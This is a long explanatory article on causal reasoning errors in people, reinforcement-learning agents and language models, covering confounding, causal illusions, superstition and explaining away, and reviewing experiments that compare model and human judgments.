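# Do learning systems inherit human causal reasoning biases or develop different ones?

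## What a causal error is and where it can come from

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cures an illness or whether a tax cut raised employment. People make regular mistakes in it, which psychologists have studied for decades. Machines that learn also make causal mistakes, including reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, and language models, which learn by predicting text. Some of these mistakes look a lot like human ones. Language models may have inherited some of them, because people wrote most of the text the models learn from. In other cases, the machine could have developed the same mistake independently. Machines also make causal mistakes that hardly anyone would make.

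### A pill that does nothing

Suppose 100 people have a mild case of an illness and 100 have a severe case. The recovery rate is 90% for mild patients and 30% for severe ones, whether or not they take a certain pill. However, 80 of the mild patients take the pill and only 20 of the severe ones do, perhaps because mild patients are well enough to get to a pharmacy. Of the 100 people who take the pill, 78 recover (72 mild and 6 severe). Of the 100 who don't, 42 recover (18 mild and 24 severe). The recovery rate is therefore 36 percentage points higher among those who take the pill, even though the pill has no effect.

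The gap is an association. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* defines one variable as associated with another if observing the one is informative about the other. Pill-taking is associated with recovery in this sense, because 60% of all patients recover, but for a patient known to have taken the pill the probability is P(recovery | pill) = 0.78.

Causation concerns what happens to recovery when someone outside the system decides who takes the pill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes such an intervention as one that overrides the usual causes of a variable and leaves the rest of the system alone, giving the randomised drug trial as an example. If a coin decides who gets the pill, each group has on average as many mild patients as severe ones, and recovery is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 with the pill and 0.6 without it. The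 computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(recovery | do(pill)) = 0.6, where "do" marks a variable that somebody set rather than observed.

Severity misleads the observer because it influences both who takes the pill and who recovers. A common cause like this, which makes two things go together although neither causes the other, is called a confounder. A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Here, one arrow runs from severity to pill-taking and another from severity to recovery, but none runs from the pill to recovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes Y when all the other variables are held fixed at at least one setting. The pill has no arrow to recovery because taking it makes no difference at either level of severity. The coin flip removes the arrow from severity to pill-taking,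 a step that *Causality, mediation and time* calls "surgery", using Pearl's term.

Even without a coin toss, one can compare patients whose illness is equally severe. Takers with mild illness recover as often as non-takers with mild illness, and the same is true of severe cases, so the association disappears within each group. Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, describe the general phenomenon, in which an association in a whole population can change, disappear or reverse in its subpopulations. Confounding can also make a treatment look worse than it is. In intensive care, sicker patients are often more likely to get a treatment, and Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*, used simulations to examine how often this makes a treatment appear useless or even harmful in studies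 when it is neither. One of the simulated cases in *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* is a vaccine against respiratory infection. Severe lung disease affected 75% of the vaccinated patients and 25% of the others, and the vaccine looked ineffective overall although it lowered infections at both levels of severity.

### When a judgment counts as an error

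Somebody who sees only the 78% and the 42% and concludes that the pill works has a false belief, but did not necessarily reason badly. The same records could have come from a different story, in which all patients start out alike, the pill keeps cases mild, and doctors record severity a week later, when 80 of the 100 takers and 20 of the 100 non-takers are mild. The graph would then run from the pill to severity and from severity to recovery, and a coin-flip trial would give 78% against 42%. Comparing mild patients with mild patients, which was right in the first story, would be a mistake here because it hides the effect the pill has through severity.

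Nothing in the records distinguishes the two stories. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) discusses Pearl's general version of this point, in which a concept is associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables alone, and causal if it cannot. The paper objects to separating causal inference from statistics, because all inference needs assumptions and is mechanical once they are made. Even so, a causal conclusion still needs assumptions that the data do not supply.

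The normative answer to a causal question is therefore the answer probability theory gives under a stated set of causal assumptions, and a causal error is a departure from that answer. Experimenters have to state which assumptions they use, because the assumptions determine what counts as an error. In the first story, the belief in the pill is wrong under the true graph, but the inference was sound under the graph of a person who had good reason to think that takers and non-takers were alike.

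Many experiments deliberately omit some of the information needed to calculate a single correct answer. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared the answers of 48 students with those of more than 20 language models on questions about two independent causes of one effect. The questions did not include how common the causes were or how strongly they worked, so no single probability was correct, but the researchers could still score the pattern of the answers. For example, if two causes are independent and nobody knows whether their effect occurred, learning about one cause should not change belief in the other, however common the causes are.

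### How the machines learn

A reinforcement-learning agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. In about the simplest version the agent keeps an estimate Q for each action and after every try moves it a little towards the reward r it has just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is a small positive number, the learning rate. Let such an agent hand out the pill, with a reward of 1 for each recovery and 0 otherwise, and let it choose by coin flip. With enough patients and a small α, both estimates settle near 0.6. The agent ends up with the right answer although it has no information about severity, because its own actions were interventions. Now apply the same rule to the records of patients who chose for themselves. The estimates drift towards 0.78 and 0.42. The illness and the algorithm are the same in both runs,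 and only the way the evidence arose differs.

A language model learns in two phases, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining it predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a very large body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, point out that pretraining is much longer than post-training and conjecture that it shapes the model more. In post-training, developers train the model on example answers to instructions, on preferences between answers, and on rewards for answers that a program can check. By then the model is in part a reinforcement learner too. Post-training can reduce errors or add new ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites one study in which intuitive biases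 of earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and another in which instruction training introduced biases that the base model lacked.

In pretraining, a language model would learn about the pill by predicting text rather than by observing patients. The text would include trial reports, tables of hospital records, and testimonials from people who took the pill, got better and concluded that it had worked. Such text contains other people's causal judgments, including bad ones, whereas an agent that learns from scratch in a simulated world receives none.

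### Where an error can start

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson described the problem that any cognitive system solves in terms of the system's goal, environment and computational limits. McCoy and colleagues based their analysis of language models on his, replacing these with the training task, the training distribution and the architecture. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) trace the cognitive biases of language models to pretraining text, architecture, and alignment training guided by the judgments of biased human raters.

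For a comparison that also includes people and simulated agents, a better division than either list is training data, learning algorithm and environment. Training data here means material that people made, including raters' preferences. The learning algorithm covers the goal, the updating rule and the architecture. The environment is the causal structure of the situation and the part of it the learner can observe. Any of the three can cause a learner to credit the useless pill, and each leads to a different prediction.

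**Training data.** If a model credits the pill because the testimonials do, removing them and retraining should shrink the error. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied social stereotypes, which are not causal errors but raise the same question of origin. A model's preference for a stereotyped sentence correlated with how often the words in question occur together in its training text. The correlation was absent at the start of training and steady from step 2,000 onwards. Yet models trained on 25 different mixtures of text had broadly similar bias profiles. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral and moved race scores in opposite directions on two tests. A pattern that appears throughout ordinary text will survive the removal of any one source, so if an error persists after one source is removed, that is only weak evidence that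 the training data didn't cause it.

A model can pick up a mistake even from text that describes it as one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o the abstracts of papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. With no abstract in the prompt, the model weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people, the figure was 1.79, although the researchers had chosen papers that present the tendency as a bias. The study tested prompts rather than training data, and loss aversion is an economic bias, not a causal error. The instruction to use only the information provided may also have encouraged some of the copying. Still, the result casts doubt on whether labelling the errors in a corpus would be enough to keep a model from learning them.

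**Learning algorithm.** A learner that counts how often pill and recovery went together, but neglects the patients who recovered without the pill, would credit the pill even in a perfectly randomized trial. This error doesn't depend on anything people have written about pills, so errors from the algorithm should also appear in learners that never saw human text, such as an agent in a simulation or a network trained on artificial sequences. They should also change when the updating rule changes and the evidence stays the same.

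*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) identifies a model's design as a possible source. Most language models process text from left to right, with each word having access only to the words before it. The paper argues that this makes them sensitive to order, much as limited working memory does in people. In its experiment with 289 people, an irrelevant number pulled estimates more strongly when it came before the background information than after it. The formal result is weaker than the title suggests, because it proves only that changing the order changes the output for some inputs, not how large the effect is or whether it resembles the human one. The 12 models tested had all learned from human text, so the tests cannot rule out the data as a source.

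**Environment.** If nobody records severity, a patient, a simulated agent and a trained statistician who assume the two groups are alike will all arrive at 78% against 42%. An error from the environment should appear in any reasonable learner with the same evidence and assumptions, and it should go away when the pill is assigned at random or when severity becomes visible. The assumptions matter because a learner that suspected a hidden difference between the groups would withhold judgment.

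The sources can also combine. An environment that hides severity misleads patients, who write testimonials that a language model then learns from. The model gets from human text an error that originated in the environment.

### Inherited, convergent and distinct errors

An inherited error is one that a machine learns from human-made data containing the same error. A convergent error is one that humans and machines share because they face similar evidence or learn in similar ways. A distinct error is a machine error that humans do not make, or make in a different form.

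Errors that people don't make are the easiest to recognise as distinct, but they can still come from the training data. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to decode a simple letter-shifting cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who knows the rule simply shifts the letters back. The model's weakness came from the statistics of text, even though no human writer had made that mistake. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji argue that models do not merely mirror their data, partly because model biases are often larger than the human ones. But a model can exaggerate a bias that it learned from its data. Their stronger evidence is that models form biases about invented social groups, on which no text existed.

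A human-like error is not enough to show that a model inherited it from people. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) infers inheritance from the fact that people wrote the training text, but human text does not reliably produce human errors. Most of the models that Dettki and colleagues tested treated two independent causes as independent, whereas people tend to let information about one affect their belief in the other. A human-like answer also doesn't reveal the process behind it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) illustrates this with two clocks that show the same time. Knowing that one is digital inside does not tell you how the other works. *CogBias* (2026) avoids assuming a shared process by using "cognitive bias" only for behaviour that resembles the human kind.

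Inferring inheritance from the resemblance between human and machine errors runs into confounding again. In a causal graph of inheritance, an arrow runs from the human error, through text, to the machine error. In a graph of convergence, shared evidence or a shared way of learning has an arrow to each error, and no arrow connects the two. Both graphs predict the resemblance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the forecasting errors of language models and those of people before ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that the models inherited human biases. In the same passage, it explains that the models learned from the same media that had shaped the forecasters' expectations. Those media are a common cause, and a higher correlation would not have removed the confounding.

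Researchers can separate the two by changing the human judgments in the text, holding the algorithm and the rest of the evidence fixed, and checking whether the error changes. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something close to this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by swapping instruction datasets between pretrained models. Outsiders can run such experiments only on models whose makers publish the training data. For other models, Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask companies to disclose their data sources and to give researchers access to saved versions of a model from successive stages of training.

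## Seeing a cause in unrelated events

The useless pill of the earlier example at least came with an association, because mild patients took it more often than severe ones. People also credit treatments when the records contain no association at all. Psychologists measure an association of this kind by its contingency, the probability of the outcome when the possible cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent:

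contingency = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause).

For the pill it was 0.78 − 0.42 = 0.36. At a contingency of zero the outcome is equally common either way, and somebody who still believes that one event brings about the other has a causal illusion. (The experiments on causal illusions assume that no confounder is hiding a real effect.)

### Frequent causes and frequent outcomes

Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review 20 years of their group's experiments, most of which follow one procedure. The participant plays a doctor and sees the records of fictitious patients one at a time, usually 40 to 50 of them. Each record shows whether the patient took a drug and whether the patient recovered. At the end, the participant rates the drug on a scale from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). A typical set of 48 patients looks like this:

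| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 27 | 9 |
| Did not take it | 9 | 3 |

The recovery rate is 75% in both rows (27 of 36 and 9 of 12), so the contingency is zero. Most people still conclude that the drug works. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* (García‐Arch, Rodríguez‐Ferreiro and Barberia, 2024) cites an experiment with these numbers in which 87% of participants gave a rating of 50 or more and only 3% gave zero.

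Ratings show a stronger illusion when recovery is common, say 75% of all patients instead of 25%, and when most patients take the drug, even if the contingency stays the same. Both changes add to the number of patients who took the drug and got better, and people tend to give these coincidences more weight than the other three kinds of case. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes an early experiment that found the effect outside medicine, in which people could press a button and watch whether a light came on. They judged the button more effective when the light came on often, even if it came on just as often without a press.

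When the possible cause is the participant's own action, psychologists call the error an illusion of control. Matute and colleagues report an experiment that suggests the illusion doesn't come from vanity. Some participants decided which patients got the drug, and each of the others watched the exact sequence of cases produced by one of the deciders. The two groups gave similar ratings. People who act do often develop stronger illusions, but largely because they act so often that they rarely see what happens when they don't.

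Part of the illusion comes from the rating scale. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) replaced the drug with a light and an electric shock, so that nobody would expect a benefit. When shocks occurred on 75% of trials whether the light was on or off, the mean rating was 56.8 on the usual scale from 0 to 100, but 39.3 on a scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100. The usual scale has no room for negative answers, its correct answer lies at an extreme that people tend to avoid, and random answers average 50. The illusion survived on the two-sided scale, even when the light and the shock each occurred on half the trials and participants knew the frequencies well. They estimated 53 shocks per 100 trials with the light on and 47 with it off, yet their mean rating was 17.0, when the correct rating was 0.

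A rating above zero can be reasonable, however. With 36 takers and 12 non-takers, the 95% margin of error on the difference in recovery is about 28 percentage points in either direction, so 48 patients can't rule out a fairly useful drug. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) notes that prior beliefs affect conclusions when samples are finite. A person who expects medicines to work therefore has some justification for a positive rating. With six times as many patients, the margin falls to about 12 points, so that justification weakens and a reasonable rating should be lower.

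### An illusion from a learning rule

A simple learning algorithm produces the same illusion. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how animals learn that one event signals another. Each cue has a strength V, and after every trial the strength of each cue that was present changes by

ΔV = k(λ − ΣV),

where k is the learning rate, λ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. This total is the learner's prediction, so the term in brackets is the prediction error. The rule resembles the reward update of the pill-dispensing agent, except that here several cues share one prediction. One of them is always the background, which stands for everything that stays the same from trial to trial, including the patients' ability to recover by themselves.

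Suppose k is 0.2 and all strengths start at zero. Every patient recovers, and the first two take the drug while the third does not.

| Patient | Drug? | Prediction | Error | Drug strength afterwards | Background strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | yes | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | no | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.456 |

Everybody recovers with or without the drug, so the contingency is zero, but the drug still has a strength of 0.32. It was present for the first two recoveries and received half the credit for them. The third recovery, without the drug, raised only the background's strength, and the rule does not lower the strength of an absent cue.

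The error corrects itself if the same pattern of two patients with the drug and one without continues. The drug's strength rises to about 0.39 after five patients. But the patients without the drug keep strengthening the background, until the drug and the background together predict more than the one recovery that follows. From the seventh patient onwards, the prediction error for patients given the drug is negative, so the drug loses strength. Its strength falls to 0.20 after 30 patients, 0.08 after 60 and 0.03 after 90, as the background takes over the prediction of recovery.

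Matute and colleagues ran the rule on four sets of trials in which the drug and the recovery were each either common (80%) or rare (20%). The learned link between the drug and recovery approached zero in all four sets, but most slowly when both were common, the condition that also produces the strongest illusions in people. The rule doesn't use people's opinions about medicine, so a machine can acquire a human-like causal illusion without inheriting it from people.

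The early illusion doesn't depend on the details of this rule, either. After the same three patients, an agent with separate estimates for "drug" and "no drug", both starting at zero, would value the drug at 0.36 and its absence at 0.20, only because it had tried the drug more often. But the details do affect whether the illusion goes away. Without a background cue, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would move the drug's strength towards 1 and leave it there.

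If people learned by the full rule, their illusions should fade as well. Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro (2019), in *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training*, tested this with 150 psychology students. Half rated a drug after seeing 48 patients, in the proportions of the table above, and the other half after seeing 288. The ratings were about the same, and the average after 288 patients was still 55.3. The longer training changed the students' predictions but not their judgment of the drug. They predicted recovery for patients without the drug 50% of the time over the first 48 patients and 73% of the time over the last 48.

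That result counts against unfinished learning as the whole explanation of the human illusion. A rule that permanently gives less weight to patients without the drug fits better. If a person multiplies the recovery rate of those patients by 0.6, the calculation gives 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.30, however many patients there are. Barberia and colleagues also found that the illusion weakened in students who had to rate the drug and estimate both recovery rates after every 48 patients. Their final rating averaged 43.8, perhaps because the questions drew attention to the patients without the drug. But García‐Arch and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that 59% of these students had kept their illusion throughout, while 41% had gradually reduced it.

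So an algorithm can produce a causal illusion in at least two ways. An illusion from slow learning shrinks as evidence accumulates, while one from unequal weighting persists. The human illusion looks more like the second kind, and resembles the one produced by the simple learning rule mainly in the early trials.

### Superstitious pigeons and game-playing agents

In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage and gave them access to food for 5 seconds every 15 seconds, whatever they did. According to Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), nearly every bird developed a stereotyped routine. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes one bird that turned anticlockwise and others that tossed their heads or hopped from side to side. Skinner thought that the food rewarded whatever a bird happened to be doing when the food arrived.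 The bird would then do this more often, so the next delivery was more likely to coincide with the same movement. He wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Cumulative Record. Chapter 40*, 2024).

Later researchers doubted this explanation. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed that the routines are behaviours that regular feeding brings out in pigeons generally, an account that Timberlake and Lucas (1985) contrast with Skinner's. A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* likewise objects that the movements differed little from bird to bird, and that animals learn a response only if it makes food more likely. Pigeons can also judge causes well. In a 1977 experiment described in Carleton University's *evolutionary reasons for believing in luck*, Peter Killeen had pigeons indicate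 whether an event had resulted from their own action or had happened at random, and they scored as well as people. If the critics are right, the routines may not involve a mistake about causes.

Skinner's explanation may suit some artificial agents better than it suits pigeons. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained a then widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm on games designed to mislead it. In one game, Invest, the player can give points to one of three bankers and get more back later. The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. In all five training runs, the agent learned to invest only with the banker who repaid soonest, then run to a far corner of the board and wait. When the banker came back with the points, the agent ran back, invested again and went to its corner. Some agents always used the top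 corner and others the bottom one.

The corner had no influence on the payment, and running there used up time in which the agent could have reinvested. But the trip took about as long as the banker took to pay. The researchers think that the agent wandered off after an early investment, received the points when it reached the corner, and after that treated the corner as part of what earned them. Once it always went there, it no longer collected cases in which it invested and stayed put, so it had no data for computing the second half of the contingency.

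The analogy with the pigeons is limited because their food came regardless of what they did, while the agent did have to invest and only its run was unnecessary. The agent may also have used the run for timing, since it saw only the screen, where its distance from the banker indicated how soon the points would arrive. In that case the corner was a useful predictor, which the agent may or may not have mistaken for a requirement. Bontrager and colleagues based their interpretation on recordings of play. A better test would be to block the corner and see whether the agent still invests.

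The variation between top and bottom corners favours an accidental origin, since the random starting point differed between runs while the game stayed the same. The agent had not learned from human text, so the superstition, if it was one, came from the algorithm and the delay built into the game. It is a convergent error only to the extent that animals or people acquire superstitions in the same way, and whether Skinner's pigeons did is still disputed.

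### When false alarms are worth it

Some false beliefs about causes may be the price of a sensible policy. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko made this argument with a mathematical model in 2009, and Carleton University's account illustrates it with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass. The rustle could be a cat or just the wind. Let p be the probability of a cat, M the cost of ignoring one, and F the cost of diving underground for nothing. Staying put costs pM on average and diving costs (1 − p)F, so the mouse should dive whenever

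p > F / (F + M).

If missing a cat is 99 times as bad for a mouse as diving needlessly, the mouse should dive whenever the probability of a cat is above 1%. At a probability of 2%, diving is the right choice even though there will be no cat 98 times out of 100.

This justifies the mouse's dive but not a belief that there is a cat, since the mouse could dive while knowing that the noise was probably the wind. Foster and Kokko therefore add that an animal cannot assign a separate probability to every pair of events. It has to treat some of them alike, and if missing a dangerous rustle is harmful enough, it does better to react to harmless ones as well. They conclude that behaviour that is or looks superstitious is inevitable in all organisms that adapt.

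The argument also applies to a reinforcement-learning agent whose rewards punish misses more than false alarms, though its bias would come from the environment. It explains less about ratings in an experiment, where a wrong answer has no consequences, although a habit formed under other conditions might persist there. Matute and colleagues report an experiment in which side effects influenced the illusion in a different way. When a useless drug always had side effects, participants gave it less often, saw more recoveries without it, and had a weaker illusion that it worked. The argument would explain language models' errors only if training had penalised missed causes more heavily than invented ones.

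### Language models rate useless medicines

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the doctor task to three models from 2024. They generated 1,000 medical scenarios with zero contingency and presented each as a written list of 20 to 100 patients. Some medicines had invented names, such as "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn", and others had labels like "Medicine Y". The rest were alternative treatments or established drugs. The models had to reply with only a number from 0 to 100.

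The mean rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered zero, while Claude answered zero in 4.6% of cases and Gemini in 20.5%. Carro and colleagues conclude that all three models are highly susceptible to the illusion of causality, and that the results favour the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it.

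The ratings alone can't carry that conclusion. The study had no human participants, and although its designers warn against direct comparison with other experiments, the nearest human results put the numbers in a different light:

| Who gave the ratings | Task with zero contingency | Mean rating, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Students (Barberia and colleagues) | Drug, 75% recover | 55.3 |
| Online participants (Ng and colleagues) | Light, 75% shocks | 56.8 |
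| Online participants (Ng and colleagues) | Light, 50% shocks | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-Mini (Carro and colleagues) | Mostly drugs, lists of patients | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Carro and colleagues) | The same | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Carro and colleagues) | The same | 33.1 |

Claude and Gemini gave lower ratings than people typically do, and only GPT-4o-Mini gave higher ones. The scale is one-sided, so it has the problems that Ng and colleagues found in studies of people, and its labels add another. Carro and colleagues told the models that 50 meant "quite effective", so a respondent who chose the middle of the scale out of uncertainty might appear to see a causal effect. The median answers of Claude and Gemini were at or near 50, which could reflect either a mild causal illusion or uncertainty.

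The study also didn't include any medicine that worked according to the records, so we can't tell whether a model that answers 75 has misread the evidence or would answer 75 for any list of patients. People's errors at zero contingency are informative because people do respond to real differences in contingency. Testing whether a model does too would require scenarios with positive and negative contingencies. If its ratings didn't follow them, that would indicate a different fault from a causal illusion.

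The ban on explanations also matters because, to get the answer right, a model must sort up to 100 patients into four groups, work out two rates and subtract one from the other. These models had to do this without writing anything down, or guess. The models might have failed because they miscounted, and a study could check this by asking for the four counts separately. Carro and colleagues propose testing chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

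Some details of the material could also have raised the ratings. In the paper's sample scenario, the first 13 patients all took the medicine and recovered, whereas experiments with people usually shuffle the cases. One of the established drugs was paracetamol for fever. Because paracetamol does reduce fever, a model using information from its training would have grounds for a positive answer, even though it was instructed to judge from the records.

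The invented medicines are more informative about the source of the error. The models rated them no lower than familiar treatments, and if anything slightly higher, so the models were not just repeating testimonials for particular drugs. They may have learned from text that medicines generally help. That expectation is reasonable, so it would be an influence of the training data but not an inherited causal illusion. Replacing the medicine with something neutral, like the light and the shock, would show how much the ratings depend on that expectation. Comparing short lists with long ones would show whether the illusion shrinks with more evidence.

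### Causal claims in text

The case for inheritance is stronger when the task resembles something people write. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper with the same main title, had the same three models act as journalists and write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between a first name and a share price. GPT-4o-Mini implied causation in 35.4% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and Claude in 17.5%. The paper cites a rate of 22% for press releases written by people. Exaggerated headlines are common in the text that models learn from, so the models could have learned this error from people. But the human figure comes from press releases about ordinary research, and similar percentages don't show that the models copied the error.

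That paper also tested superstitions. The models read that breaking a mirror is said to bring seven years of bad luck, along with two testimonies containing evidence against this, and then estimated how likely the outcome was given the cause. The mean answers ranged from 13.7 for Gemini to 57.0 for GPT-4o-Mini. The question is a poor test for an illusion, because a model that rejected the superstition should still give the ordinary probability of bad luck, which isn't zero.

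Text could also mislead a model without containing any errors. According to the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that models tend to see causal relations between events in a text where there are none. One possible reason is that people write about what causes what far more often than they list unrelated things. A model trained on such text could learn to expect causes too often, even if the writers never made that error.

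### Slot machines and newer models

Illusions of control are harder to test in a language model because the model has to act as well as read. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) had models play a slot machine and searched their written reasoning for signs of several gambling-related beliefs. Phrases about having a winning strategy, timing the machine or beating it counted as signs of an illusion of control. The researchers fixed their list of phrases in advance, so they could not choose words to suit the results. But a word like "strategy" can just as well refer to a sensible plan for when to stop. The phrases show that a model writes like a gambler, which it could have learned from text by gamblers. Its bets would show whether it treats the outcome as controllable, for instance if it staked more when allowed to press the button itself.

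Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and recruited 100 people for each of three tasks. The tasks concern related illusions but don't involve contingency ratings. In the first, people and models read 26 statements about members of one community, 18 of them favourable, and 13 about members of another, 9 of them favourable, so the proportion is the same in both. They then pick a teammate from one of the two communities. People chose the smaller community 46% of the time, GPT-5 13% and GPT-5.2 12%. In a similar choice between two companies, people picked the smaller one 40% of the time, GPT-5 9% and GPT-5.2 43%.

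Mai and colleagues are too strict in counting a preference for the larger community as an illusion. Someone who starts with no expectation about either community and updates by Bayes' rule would estimate a favourable rate of 19/28 (67.9%) for the larger one and 10/15 (66.7%) for the smaller. The difference is tiny, but someone who had to choose and consistently followed these estimates would pick the larger community every time. A control condition provides stronger evidence of bias in the models. The larger community had 16 favourable statements out of 24 and the smaller had 9 out of 13, so the same calculation favours the smaller one, yet GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time. A cautious chooser might still prefer the community with more evidence, but the models seem to give quantity more weight than this calculation does.

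The third task is closer to causal judgment. People and models rated how strongly two events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, a surge of emails came before a decision about a promotion. People gave an average of 4.34, GPT-3.5 gave 4.44, GPT-5 gave 5.54 and GPT-5.2 gave 6.24, so the newer GPT models were further from the human answer than the oldest one. It is less clear whether they were further from the truth, because the stories were written to hint at a connection and there is no way to calculate a correct rating. GPT-5.2 did respond to evidence, lowering its rating to 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection and raising it to 6.98 when records confirmed one.

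Chain of thought only partly closed the gap between the models and people. On average across the models, it narrowed the gap in the choice of a teammate from 31 percentage points to 20, and it lowered the ratings in the third task from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it. Written arithmetic can give the correct answer for a list of patients but can't settle what an ambiguous story means, so these results can't predict how the newer models would rate a useless drug.

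## Judging two possible causes of one effect

In the experiments with useless drugs, people had to decide whether a cause worked at all. People also make mistakes when they are told which causes work and only have to judge which were present.

### A ringing alarm

Either a burglar or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. The causal graph has an arrow from each cause to the alarm. A graph like this, in which two causes share one effect, is called a collider.

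Explaining away means lowering belief in one cause of an observed effect after learning that another cause was present. For example, a homeowner on holiday who gets a message that her alarm is ringing has good reason to suspect a burglar. If she then hears on the radio that an earthquake has hit her town, her suspicion should fall, since the earthquake could account for the alarm by itself. People do explain away, but less than the causal structure predicts, according to Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*.

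If the message about the alarm never reached her, the radio news should leave her belief in a burglar where it was. Earthquakes don't bring burglars, so one has no bearing on the other as long as she knows nothing about the alarm. Somebody who changes their belief anyway commits a Markov violation. (The name comes from the Markov condition, a rule that connects causal graphs to probabilities.)

### How hidden causes weaken the inference

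How far her suspicion should fall depends partly on causes that nobody has mentioned, such as a short circuit. In their 2026 comparison of students with language models, Dettki and colleagues represent such causes with the noisy-OR formula, which goes back to the psychologist Patricia Cheng:

P(E) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m1)^C1 (1 − m2)^C2

Here E is the effect, and C1 and C2 are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The strengths m1 and m2 are the probabilities that each cause, when present, produces the effect, and b is the probability that an unmentioned cause produces it. The alarm stays silent only if every possible trigger fails, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of failure and subtracts the product from 1. An absent cause doesn't change the product, because its factor has the exponent 0 and equals 1.

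The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration and don't come from any study. Let the burglar and the earthquake each have a probability of 50% and a strength of 0.8. If b is 0.1, the alarm rings with probability 0.1 when neither is present, 0.82 when one of them is, and 0.964 when both are. Now the alarm rings, and the owner knows that there was no earthquake. A burglar and no burglar were equally likely beforehand, so the probability of a burglar is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1) = 0.89. If she knows that there was an earthquake, it is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) = 0.54. The same calculation with b = 0.5 gives much smaller differences:

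| What the owner knows, apart from the alarm | Probability of a burglar, b = 0.1 | Probability of a burglar, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| There was no earthquake | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Nothing about earthquakes | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| There was an earthquake | 0.54 | 0.52 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the probability falls by 0.35 if hidden causes are rare but by only 0.12 if they are common. An alarm that often rings for no apparent reason is weak evidence of a burglar, so learning of an earthquake lowers the probability of a burglar only a little. Weak explaining away can therefore be correct for someone who assumes many hidden causes.

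The values of b and the strengths can't justify a Markov violation, because they affect the calculation only through the alarm. If she doesn't know whether the alarm rang, the probability of a burglar is 0.5 with or without an earthquake, whatever b is. To justify changing her belief, she would have to suspect a link between the causes, for instance that burglars take advantage of earthquakes, and that link would make it a different causal graph.

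### Forty-eight students

All the human data in the comparisons with language models come from one experiment by Rehder and Waldmann (2017). In *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, they studied how people reason when they have read about causal relations and when they have seen sample data. The comparisons use data from 48 undergraduates who had only read descriptions, which is closer to the situation of a language model given a prompt.

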